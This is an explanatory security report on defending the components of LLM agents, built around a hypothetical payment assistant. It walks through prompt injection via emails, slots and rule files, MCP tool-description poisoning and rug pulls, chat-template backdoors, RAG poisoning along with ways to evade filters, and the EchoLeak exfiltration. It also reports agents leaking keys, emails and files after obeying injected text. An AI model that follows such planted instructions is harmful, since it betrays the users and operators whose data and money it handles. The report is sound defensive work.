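# Security Controls for the Components of an LLM Agent: Prompt Templates, Retrieval Stores, Memory, Fine-Tuned Models and Tool Outputs

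## What are the parts of an LLM agent, and how can each be compromised?

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that software runs in a loop. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) explains that the software prompts the model, processes the output, for instance by calling a function with inputs the model has specified, and includes the result in the next prompt. Some agents can also browse the web, run code or keep a memory between sessions. NIST adds that tools make attacks more dangerous, since whoever hijacks an agent can make it run code or send data out of the system.

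Agents vary, but five components are common. The prompt template is fixed text with slots for variable values, which the operator's software fills in to build the model's instructions. The retrieval store is a searchable collection of documents from which the software copies passages that match the task. Agent memory holds information that the agent saved in one session for use in later ones. The model is often fine-tuned, meaning someone has trained a general model further on examples of the agent's kind of work. Tool outputs are the results of actions such as searching a mailbox or querying a database. Every component except the model contributes to the context, which is all the text the model receives for one step.

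### One request, from start to finish

In a hypothetical company, the accounts office uses an agent that reads suppliers' emails, looks up purchasing policy, remembers supplier details and drafts payments. The agent cannot release money; a clerk does that after looking at the draft. The company bought the model from a vendor and fine-tuned it on its own past payment cases.

A clerk types a request to prepare the payment for the March invoice from a supplier, Northgate Packaging. The software fills the slots in the prompt template with the date, the clerk's name and the request. The template also contains a fixed instruction that a change of bank details requires a phone call to the supplier. The software searches the retrieval store and copies in two passages of purchasing policy, including the rule that payments above £5,000 need a second signature. It adds a note from memory, saved in January,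 that lists Northgate's account number as ending in 4417. It then joins all of this into one sequence of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) and sends it to the model.

The model returns a tool call, a short structured message that names a function and its inputs. Here the call is a mailbox search for Northgate's invoice. Because the model executes nothing itself, the software runs the search, appends the text of the email it finds to the earlier sequence, and sends the longer sequence back. On the second pass, the model returns a call to the payment tool with the supplier's name, the account number and the sum of £4,200. The software creates the draft and appends a confirmation. On the third pass, the model returns a message for the clerk, and the loop ends because there is no further tool call. The assistant may also save a new note on Northgate to memory.

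Commercial agents work in much the same way. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that the prompt for the company's coding agent grows as the conversation continues, and that a single turn could involve hundreds of tool calls. The software must therefore manage the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can use in one call. InfoQ (2026) notes that the same loop adds both the model's reasoning and its tool calls to the prompt. An email that an agent opens early in a task can therefore still affect a payment it drafts much later.

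Agents differ in how they load memory into the context. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents, HERMES and OpenClaw. HERMES copies its saved memory into the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the agent calls a search tool. A false note in HERMES's memory is therefore present in every later session, while one in OpenClaw's has no effect until a search finds it.

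### Who can write to each component

The table applies these distinctions to the payment assistant.

| Component | Who can write to it | How long a change lasts | What it can influence | Matching control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | Developers, and anyone else with access to the code or the settings page | Until someone restores the earlier text | Every request | Version control |
| Retrieval store | Staff who file policy documents; authors of any files the store imports automatically | Until someone removes the document from the store and its index | Requests whose search returns the passage | Quarantine |
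| Agent memory | The agent, on the basis of whatever it has read; administrators of the memory database | Across sessions, until someone corrects or deletes the note | Later sessions that load the note | Write permissions and rollback |
| Fine-tuned model | The model's supplier; whoever provides or edits training examples; staff who run the training | Until the company replaces or retrains the model | Every step, or only steps where a particular trigger appears | Dataset provenance |
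| Tool output | Anyone who can email the mailbox; the operator of the tool | The current session, unless the agent saves the content | The remaining steps of the task | Instruction/data separation and typed schemas |

A fraudster could use the component in any row of the table to cause the same wrong payment. A developer could delete the template's line about phoning the supplier. A forged policy document could state that suppliers may change their bank details by email. Someone could change the last digits of Northgate's account number in the memory note. Poisoned training examples could give the model a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a phrase in an invoice could make the model accept whatever account number appears next to it. Or the email with the invoice could include an instruction to pay someone else.

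Broadly, the fewer people who can write to a component, the longer a change to it lasts and the more requests it affects. Thousands of strangers can email the accounts office, but their text normally disappears from the context when the session closes. Few people can alter the model, but an alteration can be very hard to remove. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both further fine-tuning by the customer and additional safety training. A buyer also cannot inspect a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, the way programmers can often audit open-source code.

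Memory is the exception. A stranger has no access to the memory database, but the agent writes to it based on what strangers send, so one email can have as lasting an effect as an administrator's edit. Dash and colleagues distinguish four routes by which strangers' input can reach memory. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an injection affects one session in a system without memory but persists in a system with it.

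### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in a model's context to make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. NIST calls the injection direct when the attacker is the system's primary user. A clerk who tries to get the assistant to ignore the second-signature rule is attempting direct injection. The company can limit the damage much as it would without an agent, by capping the amount any clerk may pay.

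In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts instructions into content that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if the user or operator had given them. The victim is often the user, who has typed nothing unusual. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, then running on GPT-4, and on their own test applications. They distinguished passive delivery, in which the attacker plants text on a web page and waits for a search to retrieve it, from active delivery, in which the attacker sends it, for example by email. The payment assistant is open to active delivery because it is designed to read strangers' emails. Greshake and colleagues also noted that an injection could outlast the session if the model copied it into memory.

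Some of the fraudster's options involve no injection, so a defence that looks for instructions in data will find none. An email announcing that Northgate has changed banks supplies a false fact rather than an order, and an honest supplier might send the same sentence. Dash and colleagues give the example of a network manual that describes re-entering one's password at an attacker's site as standard procedure. They point out that such text is indistinguishable from legitimate content when it arrives.

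### Why the model cannot rely on a label

Older systems had the same weakness until engineers separated data from commands. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, gives the example of the telephone network, where callers could once whistle control tones down the line because voice and commands shared a channel. Signaling System 7, a standard from the 1980s, moved the commands to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Similarly, parameterised queries protect databases against SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. The query passes the field's content to the database engine as data, so the engine never interprets it as a command.

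Language models have no equivalent so far. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a model only predicts the next token from the preceding text, with no internal distinction between data and instructions. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a reference to the security term "confused deputy", which means a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf.

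Software puts role tags around each stretch of text in the context to mark it as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself, and developers train models to rank these sources. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes one such ranking, a chain of command that gives every instruction an authority level the model should respect. But the tags are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and no part of the software makes the model follow them. It learns to do so in training, by methods whose success varies.

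Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how far role tags determine a model's internal representation of text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity alone. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then took real user messages from 200 conversations and relabelled them as tool output. The classifier still assigned the text to the user with an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent, depending on the model, and to a tool with at most 20 per cent. The models' internal representation of these messages therefore reflected how they were written more than how they were tagged.

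This confusion also correlated with whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, Ye and colleagues kept the command constant and varied the words around it. The attack succeeded in 2 per cent of cases where the command registered least strongly as the user's and in 70 per cent of cases where it registered most strongly. The internal measurements come from four open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and whether larger models represent roles in the same way remains to be tested. Models can also resist attacks without attending to labels. In a separate test, a plain command hidden in a web page worked at most 2 per cent of the time on every model but one. Ye and colleagues attribute that resistance to familiarity with known attacks, because the same models were vulnerable to a less familiar kind of text. If they are right, a low attack success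 rate on a standard test is weak evidence that a model will resist attacks worded differently.

### Outsiders, suppliers and insiders

What an attacker can do to the assistant depends mostly on his level of access. An outsider controls only content, such as an email he sends or a web page he publishes, and he must rely on the agent to bring his text into the context. Dash and colleagues assume this kind of attacker in their experiments. He cannot read or edit the memory store, change the system prompt, pose as the user or observe the model's reasoning, and he does not know which model is running. This is the weakest of the three attacker positions and by far the most common, since it requires only an email address.

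A supplier provides something that the company installs or builds on. NIST describes attackers who offer maliciously designed models to developers, and *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) also lists training datasets, fine-tuning pipelines, the databases behind retrieval, and third-party "skills" that extend what an agent can do as points of entry. A malicious supplier doesn't have to get the model to follow his instructions over the company's, because what he supplies becomes part of the system.

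*Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a post from the security organisation OWASP by a researcher who co-leads its work on memory poisoning, describes a case from Cisco. A developer using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, copied a code repository. The agent noticed missing packages and suggested installing them, and the developer approved. That one approval let hostile content reach the agent's persistent memory, its global hooks (scripts that can run during any interaction) and, through memory, the system prompt. The content remained active across projects and reboots. Anthropic then stopped placing user memories in the system prompt, which closed the path Cisco had reported. The account is Cisco's description of a weakness it found itself, and describes no attack by criminals.

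An insider is someone with write access to a component, such as a developer, a database administrator, or a thief with an administrator's password. The same defences apply to all of them. An insider can delete the line about phoning suppliers, or type new digits into the memory note, without deceiving the model. Research on prompt injection mostly does not cover insiders. Dash and colleagues explicitly exclude them, and the four capabilities that NIST lists for attackers on generative AI (control of training data, of queries, of outside resources and of the model) do not include editing the application's own template. Even a filter that catches every hostile email does not stop an insider, so the company needs ordinary access rights, review and records.

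### Preventing, limiting and recovering

Some controls prevent a bad change from getting into a component or a bad instruction from taking effect. Others limit what it can do if it gets through, and the rest let the company detect the change and undo it. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) recommends all three kinds: isolation and records of origin for memory, the fewest possible permissions for tools, and monitoring with corrective rollback while the agent runs.

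Quarantine, memory write permissions and instruction/data separation are preventive controls. Quarantine keeps new documents where the agent cannot read them until someone has checked them. Memory write permissions restrict who or what may save a note, and instruction/data separation covers any method meant to stop a model from obeying text that it should only process. A typed schema is mainly a limit. It is a machine-checked description of the fields a message may contain and the values each may take, so it can reject a payment to an account that is not on an approved list, whatever led the model to propose it. Rollback returns a component to an earlier recorded state. Provenance is a record of where an item came from, who wrote it, when, and how it changed. It prevents little by itself, but it helps investigators find everything from the same bad source. Version control stores each edit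 with its author and date. A required review can stop an edit before it goes live, and the history allows someone to reverse it afterwards.

NIST and David C both warn against relying on prevention alone. NIST finds that current mitigations do not fully protect against every technique, and suggests that designers assume injection is possible wherever a model is exposed to untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the operator or the user could have written or changed. David C advises putting more effort into safeguards outside the model that constrain its actions, reasoning that a hijacked agent is as dangerous as the tools it can call. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), another survey, also favours layered controls: constrained permissions, sandboxes, human confirmation of sensitive actions, and independent checks of a plan before the agent carries it out.

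The clerk who releases the money is already one such layer for the payment assistant, but how much protection she adds depends on what the draft payment shows her. If it shows only a supplier's name and a sum, she will approve a payment to the wrong account along with all the others. She has a reason to call the supplier if it also shows that the account number differs from January's and came from an email received that morning. The software can show her this only if it recorded the number's source when the number entered the context.

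## How are prompt templates altered, and what does version control protect?

Besides the template file, a model can get instructions from the values that fill the template's slots, some of which come from strangers. The software also often adds third-party text, such as tool descriptions, which the model tends to obey as readily as the template. An attacker can tamper with any of these. Version control protects the template's fixed text well, and a related technique called pinning extends that protection to third-party text. Neither protects slot values, because they are supposed to change between requests.

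### Edits to the operator's own text

Early on 14 May 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Grok then kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI's statement, quoted by IT-Online, the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the edit bypassed xAI's existing code review process for prompt changes. Neowin (2025) notes that xAI did not disclose who that was. xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

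Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists the remedies xAI promised: publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, adding checks so that employees cannot change a prompt without review, and having a team work around the clock to deal with bad answers that automated systems miss. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot a bad edit only if the service is running the published text, which they cannot confirm. The added checks address the failure in May, when someone was able to get around the existing review process.

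Two months later, an intruder added a prompt to Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant that programmers install as an editor extension. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) dates the insertion to 13 July from public commit logs. According to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), the prompt told the assistant to delete local files and cloud resources, including storage buckets, servers and user accounts, and presented this as a cleaning task.

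AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that an access token in the build system's configuration had overly broad permissions. The intruder used it to commit code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. A syntax error stopped the code from running. AWS revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. Version control recorded the bad commit but did not keep it out of the release.

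### Version control, step by step

Suppose the payment assistant's template is stored in a text box on a settings page, as many are. Anyone with the password can delete the line about phoning suppliers, and nobody will know who deleted it or when. The company can fix this in six steps.

Developers move the template into a repository, as they do with program code. Each recorded edit now includes a line-by-line comparison to the previous version, so the deletion of the phone rule shows up as one missing line.

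The repository blocks an edit until a second reviewer, someone other than its author, approves it. For this template, the reviewers should include someone from accounts who knows why it has a sentence about phone calls, because a developer might well approve the removal of that sentence as tidying.

An automated deployment pipeline installs the approved version of the template. Nothing else can write to the running template, including any person's login. The Grok incident suggests that xAI lacked this control. The pipeline's own credentials need the same care, as the Amazon Q incident showed. A build job has to read the repository but rarely needs permission to commit to it. The pipeline should release only commits that a reviewer has approved.

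Before each deployment, the pipeline runs regression tests, a fixed set of requests, against the new template. In one test, an email from a supplier gives a new account number, and the test fails if the assistant drafts a payment to that account without first asking for a phone call. Model output varies, so each test should run several times. These tests catch careless edits and crude sabotage, but they are poor at finding an instruction that takes effect only when a particular phrase appears, because the requests probably don't contain that phrase.

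**Logged hash.** A hash is a short string computed from a text so that changing even one character gives a different result. On each request, the software computes the hash of the template with its slots still empty, writes it to the log, and refuses to continue if it differs from the hash of the approved version. The comparison catches edits that bypassed the pipeline. If the accounts office learns on Friday that a bad template went live on Tuesday, an investigator can search the log for its hash and list every payment drafted under it. The approved hash has to be stored where the people who can edit the template cannot change it, or an insider can change both.

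**Rollback.** The pipeline reinstalls an earlier version in a single action, which someone should rehearse beforehand. Rollback restores the text but doesn't undo anything the assistant has since done, such as drafting payments or saving notes to memory. It also works best when the operator runs the software. AWS could withdraw version 1.84.0 from distribution, but it had to ask customers to remove the copies already on their machines. It published that version's hash, which lets customers identify any remaining copies.

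These steps do not prevent a harmful edit when the author and reviewer collude or the reviewer approves everything, but they ensure that the edit is recorded with a name and a date.

### Rule files

Coding assistants often load a rule file at the start of a session, a document in the project folder that tells the assistant which conventions to follow, and treat it much like the operator's template. A developer who copies a stranger's project also copies its rule file, so a stranger can write standing instructions for the developer's assistant. Memory files that an agent loads into its system prompt raise a similar problem, although the agent writes those files itself.

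AWS confirmed in October 2025 that two of its coding assistants had a closely related weakness, prompt injection through malicious project files (*Amazon Q Developer and Kiro*, 2025). The attack required an open chat session and a command that accessed the malicious file, but the assistants could run common search commands without asking the user for confirmation. In some cases, invisible control characters could obscure the malicious commands. A rule file makes the attack easier because the assistant reads it without a search.

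A rule file is usually already in a repository, so changes to it go through ordinary review. But reviewers cannot see invisible characters, so the repository should automatically reject changes that contain them. The payment assistant has an equivalent weakness if its software appends a "house rules" document from a shared folder to the template. Anyone who can edit the folder can then edit the assistant's instructions, even if the template itself is protected.

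### Tool descriptions

Agents increasingly get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard released in late 2024 for connecting agents to outside services. Each service, called an MCP server, describes its tools in ordinary language. The agent's software adds these descriptions to the model's context as guidance on when and how to use the tools, so whoever runs the server writes part of the agent's instructions.

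In April 2025, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer of the security firm Invariant Labs reported two experiments in *MCP Security Notification*. In the first, they built a tool that adds two numbers and hid instructions in its description. When they connected it to Cursor, a popular coding agent, the agent read the user's private login keys and sent them to the tool's server in an extra input field. Cursor did ask the user to confirm the call, but the dialog box didn't show the full input. In the second experiment, they connected two servers, one trusted and one hostile. The hostile tool's description contained a false rule about the trusted server's email tool, and the agent sent every email to the attacker even when the user had named another recipient. This attack didn't require the agent to call the hostile tool. Checking only the descriptions of a company's dangerous tools, such as the one that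 drafts payments, is therefore not enough.

A server's operator can also change a tool's description after the customer has approved the tool, which Invariant Labs called a "rug pull". *MCPGuard* (2025) recounts a case the firm disclosed, in which a fact-of-the-day tool later began sending the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker's phone number. The weakness is partly in the client, the agent's side of the connection. According to *ETDI* (2025), clients typically approve a tool by its name or for a session and do not recheck its full definition on later calls. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, found in March 2026 that clients still did not alert users when a definition changed.

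In June 2026 Microsoft's incident response team described an attack of this kind on an agent much like the payment assistant. A finance team connects its agent to a third-party tool that checks suppliers' bank details. The team's service owner approves the tool without a separate security review. Later, a developer at the tool's vendor updates its description without changing its name or visible summary. The new text tells the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary to each check, supposedly to help detect fraud. An analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier, gets a sensible answer, and never learns that invoice data has left the company. Microsoft presents this as a pattern and names no victim, but reports that such techniques were being used in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents. It advises companies to review a changed tool description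 as strictly as a changed system prompt.

### How pinning catches a changed description

Invariant Labs recommended pinning, or recording the hash of a tool's description on approval and checking it before each use. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) notes that MCP has no built-in way to do this, so the agent's software must do it.

For the payment assistant, a reviewer would read the complete definition of the bank-details tool when the company approves it, and the software would store a copy with its hash, say one beginning 3f9a. At the start of every session, the software would fetch the definition from the server and compute the hash again. If the result began c07e instead, the software could not tell whether the supplier had corrected a spelling mistake or added a demand for thirty invoices. Either way, it would withhold the tool from the model and show a reviewer the old and new texts side by side.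 The reviewer would then either approve the new version and its hash or remove the tool.

The hash has to cover the whole definition, including the short explanation of each input field, where *MCPThreatHive* reports that attackers can also hide instructions. The software should also give the model the exact text it checked. If it checks one copy and then fetches another, the server can send a clean description the first time and a hostile one the second.

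Pinning has two important gaps. If a tool's description was already hostile when it was approved, its hash remains valid. The hash also covers only what the server declares about the tool, so the program behind it can change without affecting the hash. *MCP-38* lists altered code, redirected network addresses and compromised dependencies alongside swapped descriptions. If the operator of a bank-details tool started logging every account number it received, the tool would still pass the check. The pinned definition also doesn't cover the text a tool returns, which needs separate defences.

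### Chat templates inside model files

The model comes with another template, called the chat template. This small program adds the role tags and turns a list of messages into the single sequence the model expects. It runs on every request, after the operator's software has filled in its own template. In GGUF, a common file format for compressed open-weight models, the chat template is stored in the same file as the weights. Many GGUF files are produced by volunteers rather than the original developers. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026.

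Fogel and colleagues showed that someone who republishes a model can put a backdoor in its prompt template without changing the weights. The altered template produces exactly the same text as the clean one unless the latest message in the conversation contains a trigger phrase. If it does, the template adds the attacker's instruction to the start of that text, ahead of the operator's system prompt. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code in a file that may have hundreds.

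They tested 18 models of 1 to 72 billion parameters on factual questions, with a hidden instruction to give plausible wrong answers when a trigger was present. Average accuracy fell from 90 to 15 per cent with the trigger and barely changed without it. They then tested three smaller models, of 8 to 20 billion parameters, as agents on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks that includes banking. With the trigger present, the three models carried out the attacker's task in 61, 69 and 19 per cent of runs. Without it, the figure never exceeded 0.8 per cent. The researchers attribute the lowest result not to refusals but to the model often focusing on the user's task or running out of room while reasoning.

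Defences against prompt injection did little here. Marking outside content with delimiters made no measurable difference on AgentDojo, which is unsurprising because the hostile instruction was in the system prompt. On a second benchmark, a warning in the prompt cut one model's rate from 83 to 36 per cent, but the agent then failed every legitimate task. Hugging Face's security scans, which look for malware and unsafe file contents, did not flag a poisoned model that the researchers uploaded. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack in which the template inserts the backdoor instruction before the system prompt or the user's message.

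Comparing a chat template's text with the original works better than testing the model's behaviour, because a comparison reveals any added lines, while a test has to include the trigger. Fogel and colleagues recommend extracting the template from the downloaded file and comparing it with the one the original developer published. They caution that companies often customise chat templates for good reasons, so the comparison would raise constant false alarms. That is less of a problem for a company with version control. It can compare the file with the developer's original once, on adoption, have someone explain every difference, and from then on compare only with its own approved copy. A signature on the model file would show who produced it, but a reviewer would still have to read the template.

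The payment company's log should therefore record, for each request, hashes of its own template, the chat template, any rule files and every tool definition. A hash of the operator's template alone would have stayed the same in all of these attacks.

### A hostile value in a slot

Suppose the company has done all this. Suppliers register through a web form, and the template inserts the supplier's registered name into a line identifying whose payment the model is preparing. A fraudster registers a company and types "Northgate Packaging" in the name field, followed by an instruction to skip the phone call about new bank details because staff have already made it.

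When a clerk next requests a payment to this supplier, the software computes the template's hash and finds that it matches. The repository shows no edits since March, and the regression tests passed with ordinary names in the slot. The software then fills in the name, which places the fraudster's sentence among the company's own instructions, a few lines from the rule it contradicts. The model may well obey it. In an email, the same sentence would have reached the model labelled as tool output, which is at least some signal that it comes from outside, but here it carries the operator's label.

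Hashing the completed text instead would not help, because it differs with every date, clerk and supplier, and there is no approved version to compare it with. Logging the slot values and their sources is still worthwhile, so that an investigator can find the sentence later.

Escaping a value, which means marking its special characters so that they lose their special function, works in SQL but gives a prompt only limited protection. A SQL database follows a fixed grammar in which a quotation mark ends a piece of text and an escaped one doesn't, so an attacker who cannot produce a working quotation mark cannot get out of the data field. A language model has no such grammar. The fraudster's sentence contains only letters, spaces and ordinary punctuation, so there is nothing in it to escape. If the software wraps the name in tags, escaping angle brackets is worthwhile because it prevents the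 value from closing the tag early, but the model still reads the sentence inside the tag and may act on it.

David C advises against relying on filters for suspicious phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

### Slot rules that help

The most effective rule is to fill slots from data the company controls. The date can come from the system clock and the clerk's name from her login. For the supplier, the software can look up a name that accounts staff entered after checking the company register, so nothing the supplier typed reaches the template. Where a slot must take outside text, a length limit and a ban on line breaks and invisible characters leave the attacker less room, though a short instruction can still fit in sixty characters.

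Longer outside text, such as a supplier's comment, should not go into the system prompt. The software can put it in a later message and mark it as data. David C thinks such marking helps make injection harder, but warns customers to distrust any product that claims to stop injection.

Developers must also keep slot values separate from the template's structure. LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, had a flaw in this separation, because a slot in its templates could name a part of an object as well as a simple value. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1518* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, someone who could write the template could use this to reach internal data, in some cases including environment variables, where programs often keep passwords. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65106* (2025) dates the original advisory to 20 November 2025. The developers fixed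 the clearest case by allowing only simple names in slots. They also restricted Jinja2, a more powerful template language, but reversed that change after it broke existing templates, and advised users to accept Jinja2 templates only from trusted sources. In April 2026, OSV's *GHSA-926x-3r5x-gfhw* (2026) recorded that the validation was incomplete because it did not cover two kinds of template or slots nested inside formatting instructions.

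The software that evaluates the slots here follows a fixed grammar, so strict validation can work, as it does in SQL. Neither flaw affected applications whose developers wrote the templates and let users supply only the values. A settings page that lets any member of staff rewrite the template would have exposed the company to both flaws. Even a fully patched LangChain would have passed the fraudster's registered name through unchanged.

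The remaining defense is to limit what an instruction can achieve once the model follows it. David C endorses a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. A supplier is not entitled to waive the phone call, so a model reading the supplier's name field should not be able to waive it either. If the payment software accepts a new account number only after a clerk has recorded the call in a separate system, the sentence in the name field can still mislead the model, but the draft will fail.

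## How do poisoned documents reach an answer, and what does quarantine stop?

The payment assistant's retrieval store holds purchasing policy that was not in the model's training data. Searching the store and adding the results to the context is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A forged document in the store can change the assistant's decisions without any change to the template or model that the company approved.

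### How a search selects passages

When a document enters the store, the software splits it into passages, often of about a hundred words. An embedding model, a small neural network separate from the LLM, converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When the assistant searches, the software converts the query into a vector too, compares it with the passages' vectors and copies the k most similar passages into the context. Researchers often set k to 5 or 10.

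A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

To get q · p, the software multiplies the numbers in the same positions in the two lists and adds the results. ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the query is (3, 4) and a passage is (4, 3), then q · p is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. A passage at (5, 0) scores 15/25, or 0.60, and ranks lower.

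The score reflects only whether a passage is about the same subject as the query. A forged policy on changing bank details can score as high as the genuine one, because the formula doesn't account for who wrote the text or whether it is true.

### The two conditions for a successful attack

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a poisoned passage must meet. The search must return it for the attacker's chosen question, and once it is in the context, it must make the model give the attacker's answer. The paper assumes an attacker who can add a few texts to the store but cannot read what is already there or query the model. The weakest attacker it considers also knows nothing about the embedding model.

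Each poisoned document met the conditions by joining two pieces of text. The first was the target question, because no text is more similar to a question than the question itself. The second was a short false passage that an LLM wrote to support the wrong answer.

The researchers added five such passages for each of 100 questions to a store of 2.68 million texts from Wikipedia, with k set to 5. Google's PaLM 2 then gave the attacker's answer to 97 per cent of the questions. On two larger stores, the figures were 99 and 91 per cent. In the first store, passages containing only the question succeeded 3 per cent of the time, because the search returned them but they contained no false answer. Passages without the question succeeded 69 per cent of the time, because the search often missed them.

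Such an attack is hard to notice in ordinary use. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that the attack did not target, the search returned a poisoned passage for 0.3 per cent of them, and none of the answers changed. So a clerk who checks the assistant's answers on travel expenses will not discover a forged rule on bank details.

They also tested an agent that chose its own search queries. The attack succeeded in 72, 58 and 52 per cent of cases on the three stores. These rates are lower, perhaps because the agent's queries differed from the question the attacker had copied. But the attack does not require an exact match. When the researchers reworded the questions before searching the first store, the success rate fell only from 97 to 87 per cent.

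The attacker doesn't have to fill the whole context either. With one poisoned passage among the five retrieved, the model gave the wrong answer 48 per cent of the time, and with three, 84 per cent. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, an attack that uses only one passage per question. The models that Zou and colleagues tested are now old, and current ones may be better at weighing one odd passage against four sound ones, but they would have no sound passages to compare if all five were poisoned.

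### Why filters look better than they are

Most published defences check retrieved passages and discard suspicious ones before they reach the model. Zou and colleagues found that simple versions did little. Removing exact duplicates made no difference because an LLM had worded each false passage differently. Filtering out passages with high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, helped little because the false passages were fluent.

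Researchers reported near-perfect detection for later filters. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, argue that many of these results depend on how researchers built the poisoned passages. At least 8 of the 21 published evaluations they surveyed used passages with the target question copied into them, as in PoisonedRAG. A filter can catch those passages by spotting the question, without assessing the content. An attacker can avoid this by leaving the question out.

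In a test, the search still returned 93 per cent of PoisonedRAG's own passages after the copied question was deleted from them and nothing else was changed. The table gives the results for four filters. RAGuard checks how predictable a passage is and how closely it matches the query. TrustRAG and RAGDefender look for groups of similar passages.

| Filter | Poisoned passages missed, question included | Poisoned passages missed, question deleted | Clean passages discarded, question deleted |
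|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity threshold | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7.0% | 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 11.7% |

TrustRAG and RAGDefender worked better because PoisonedRAG's five passages for each question still resembled one another. An attack that uses a single passage, like CorruptRAG, would give them no such similarity to detect.

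Filters that catch poisoned passages also discard clean ones. On a store of financial documents, TrustRAG missed under 1 per cent of the poisoned passages but discarded 67 per cent of the clean ones. A payment assistant with that filter would often have to work without the policy it needs. Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report how many clean passages the filter discarded at the setting its designers would use. *GuardRAG* (2026) measures this loss for a newer defence and includes tests against attacks adapted to that defence.

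Even a filter that can tell poisoned passages from clean ones may fail if its threshold is set wrong. Kumar and Sahaym built a filter that scores each passage and blocks those above a threshold. In a medical store it caught every poisoned passage, all of which were unusually short. When they padded the passages to normal length with shuffled words, the filter missed 98.6 per cent of them. It still tended to score poisoned passages higher than clean ones, so a lower threshold would have cut the misses to 32 per cent, but it would also have discarded 5 per cent of clean passages. A company that had already set its threshold would have had almost no protection against the padded passages and no warning that the filter was missing them.

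These tests were small, with 40 questions each and stores of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, and the researchers rebuilt most of the filters themselves, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other stores. The evidence that a filter relied on the wrong clue is stronger, because one easy edit to the attacker's text is enough to show it. Attackers are also adapting. *InceptionRAG* (2026) introduces an attack designed for stealth and measures how often it succeeds against each of five filters.

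### EchoLeak: a retrieved email that leaked files

Retrieved text can make an assistant disclose data as well as give a wrong answer. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails and documents, so anyone who can email an employee can add a document to what Copilot searches. In January 2025 the firm Aim Security found that one email was enough to steal internal data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack step by step.

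The email's instructions were phrased as a normal request to its human recipient, which got them past Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question and the search returned the email. Copilot then had the outsider's text and the employee's internal documents in one context. Following the email's instructions, it put sensitive details from the documents into the web address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers, but missed this one because it was written in a less common notation.

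The employee's app then tried to load the image automatically, which would send the data in its address to the attacker. A browser rule blocked images from unapproved sites, but the attacker got round it by routing the request through an approved Microsoft Teams service. The employee did not click anything and saw at most a broken image.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and it became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

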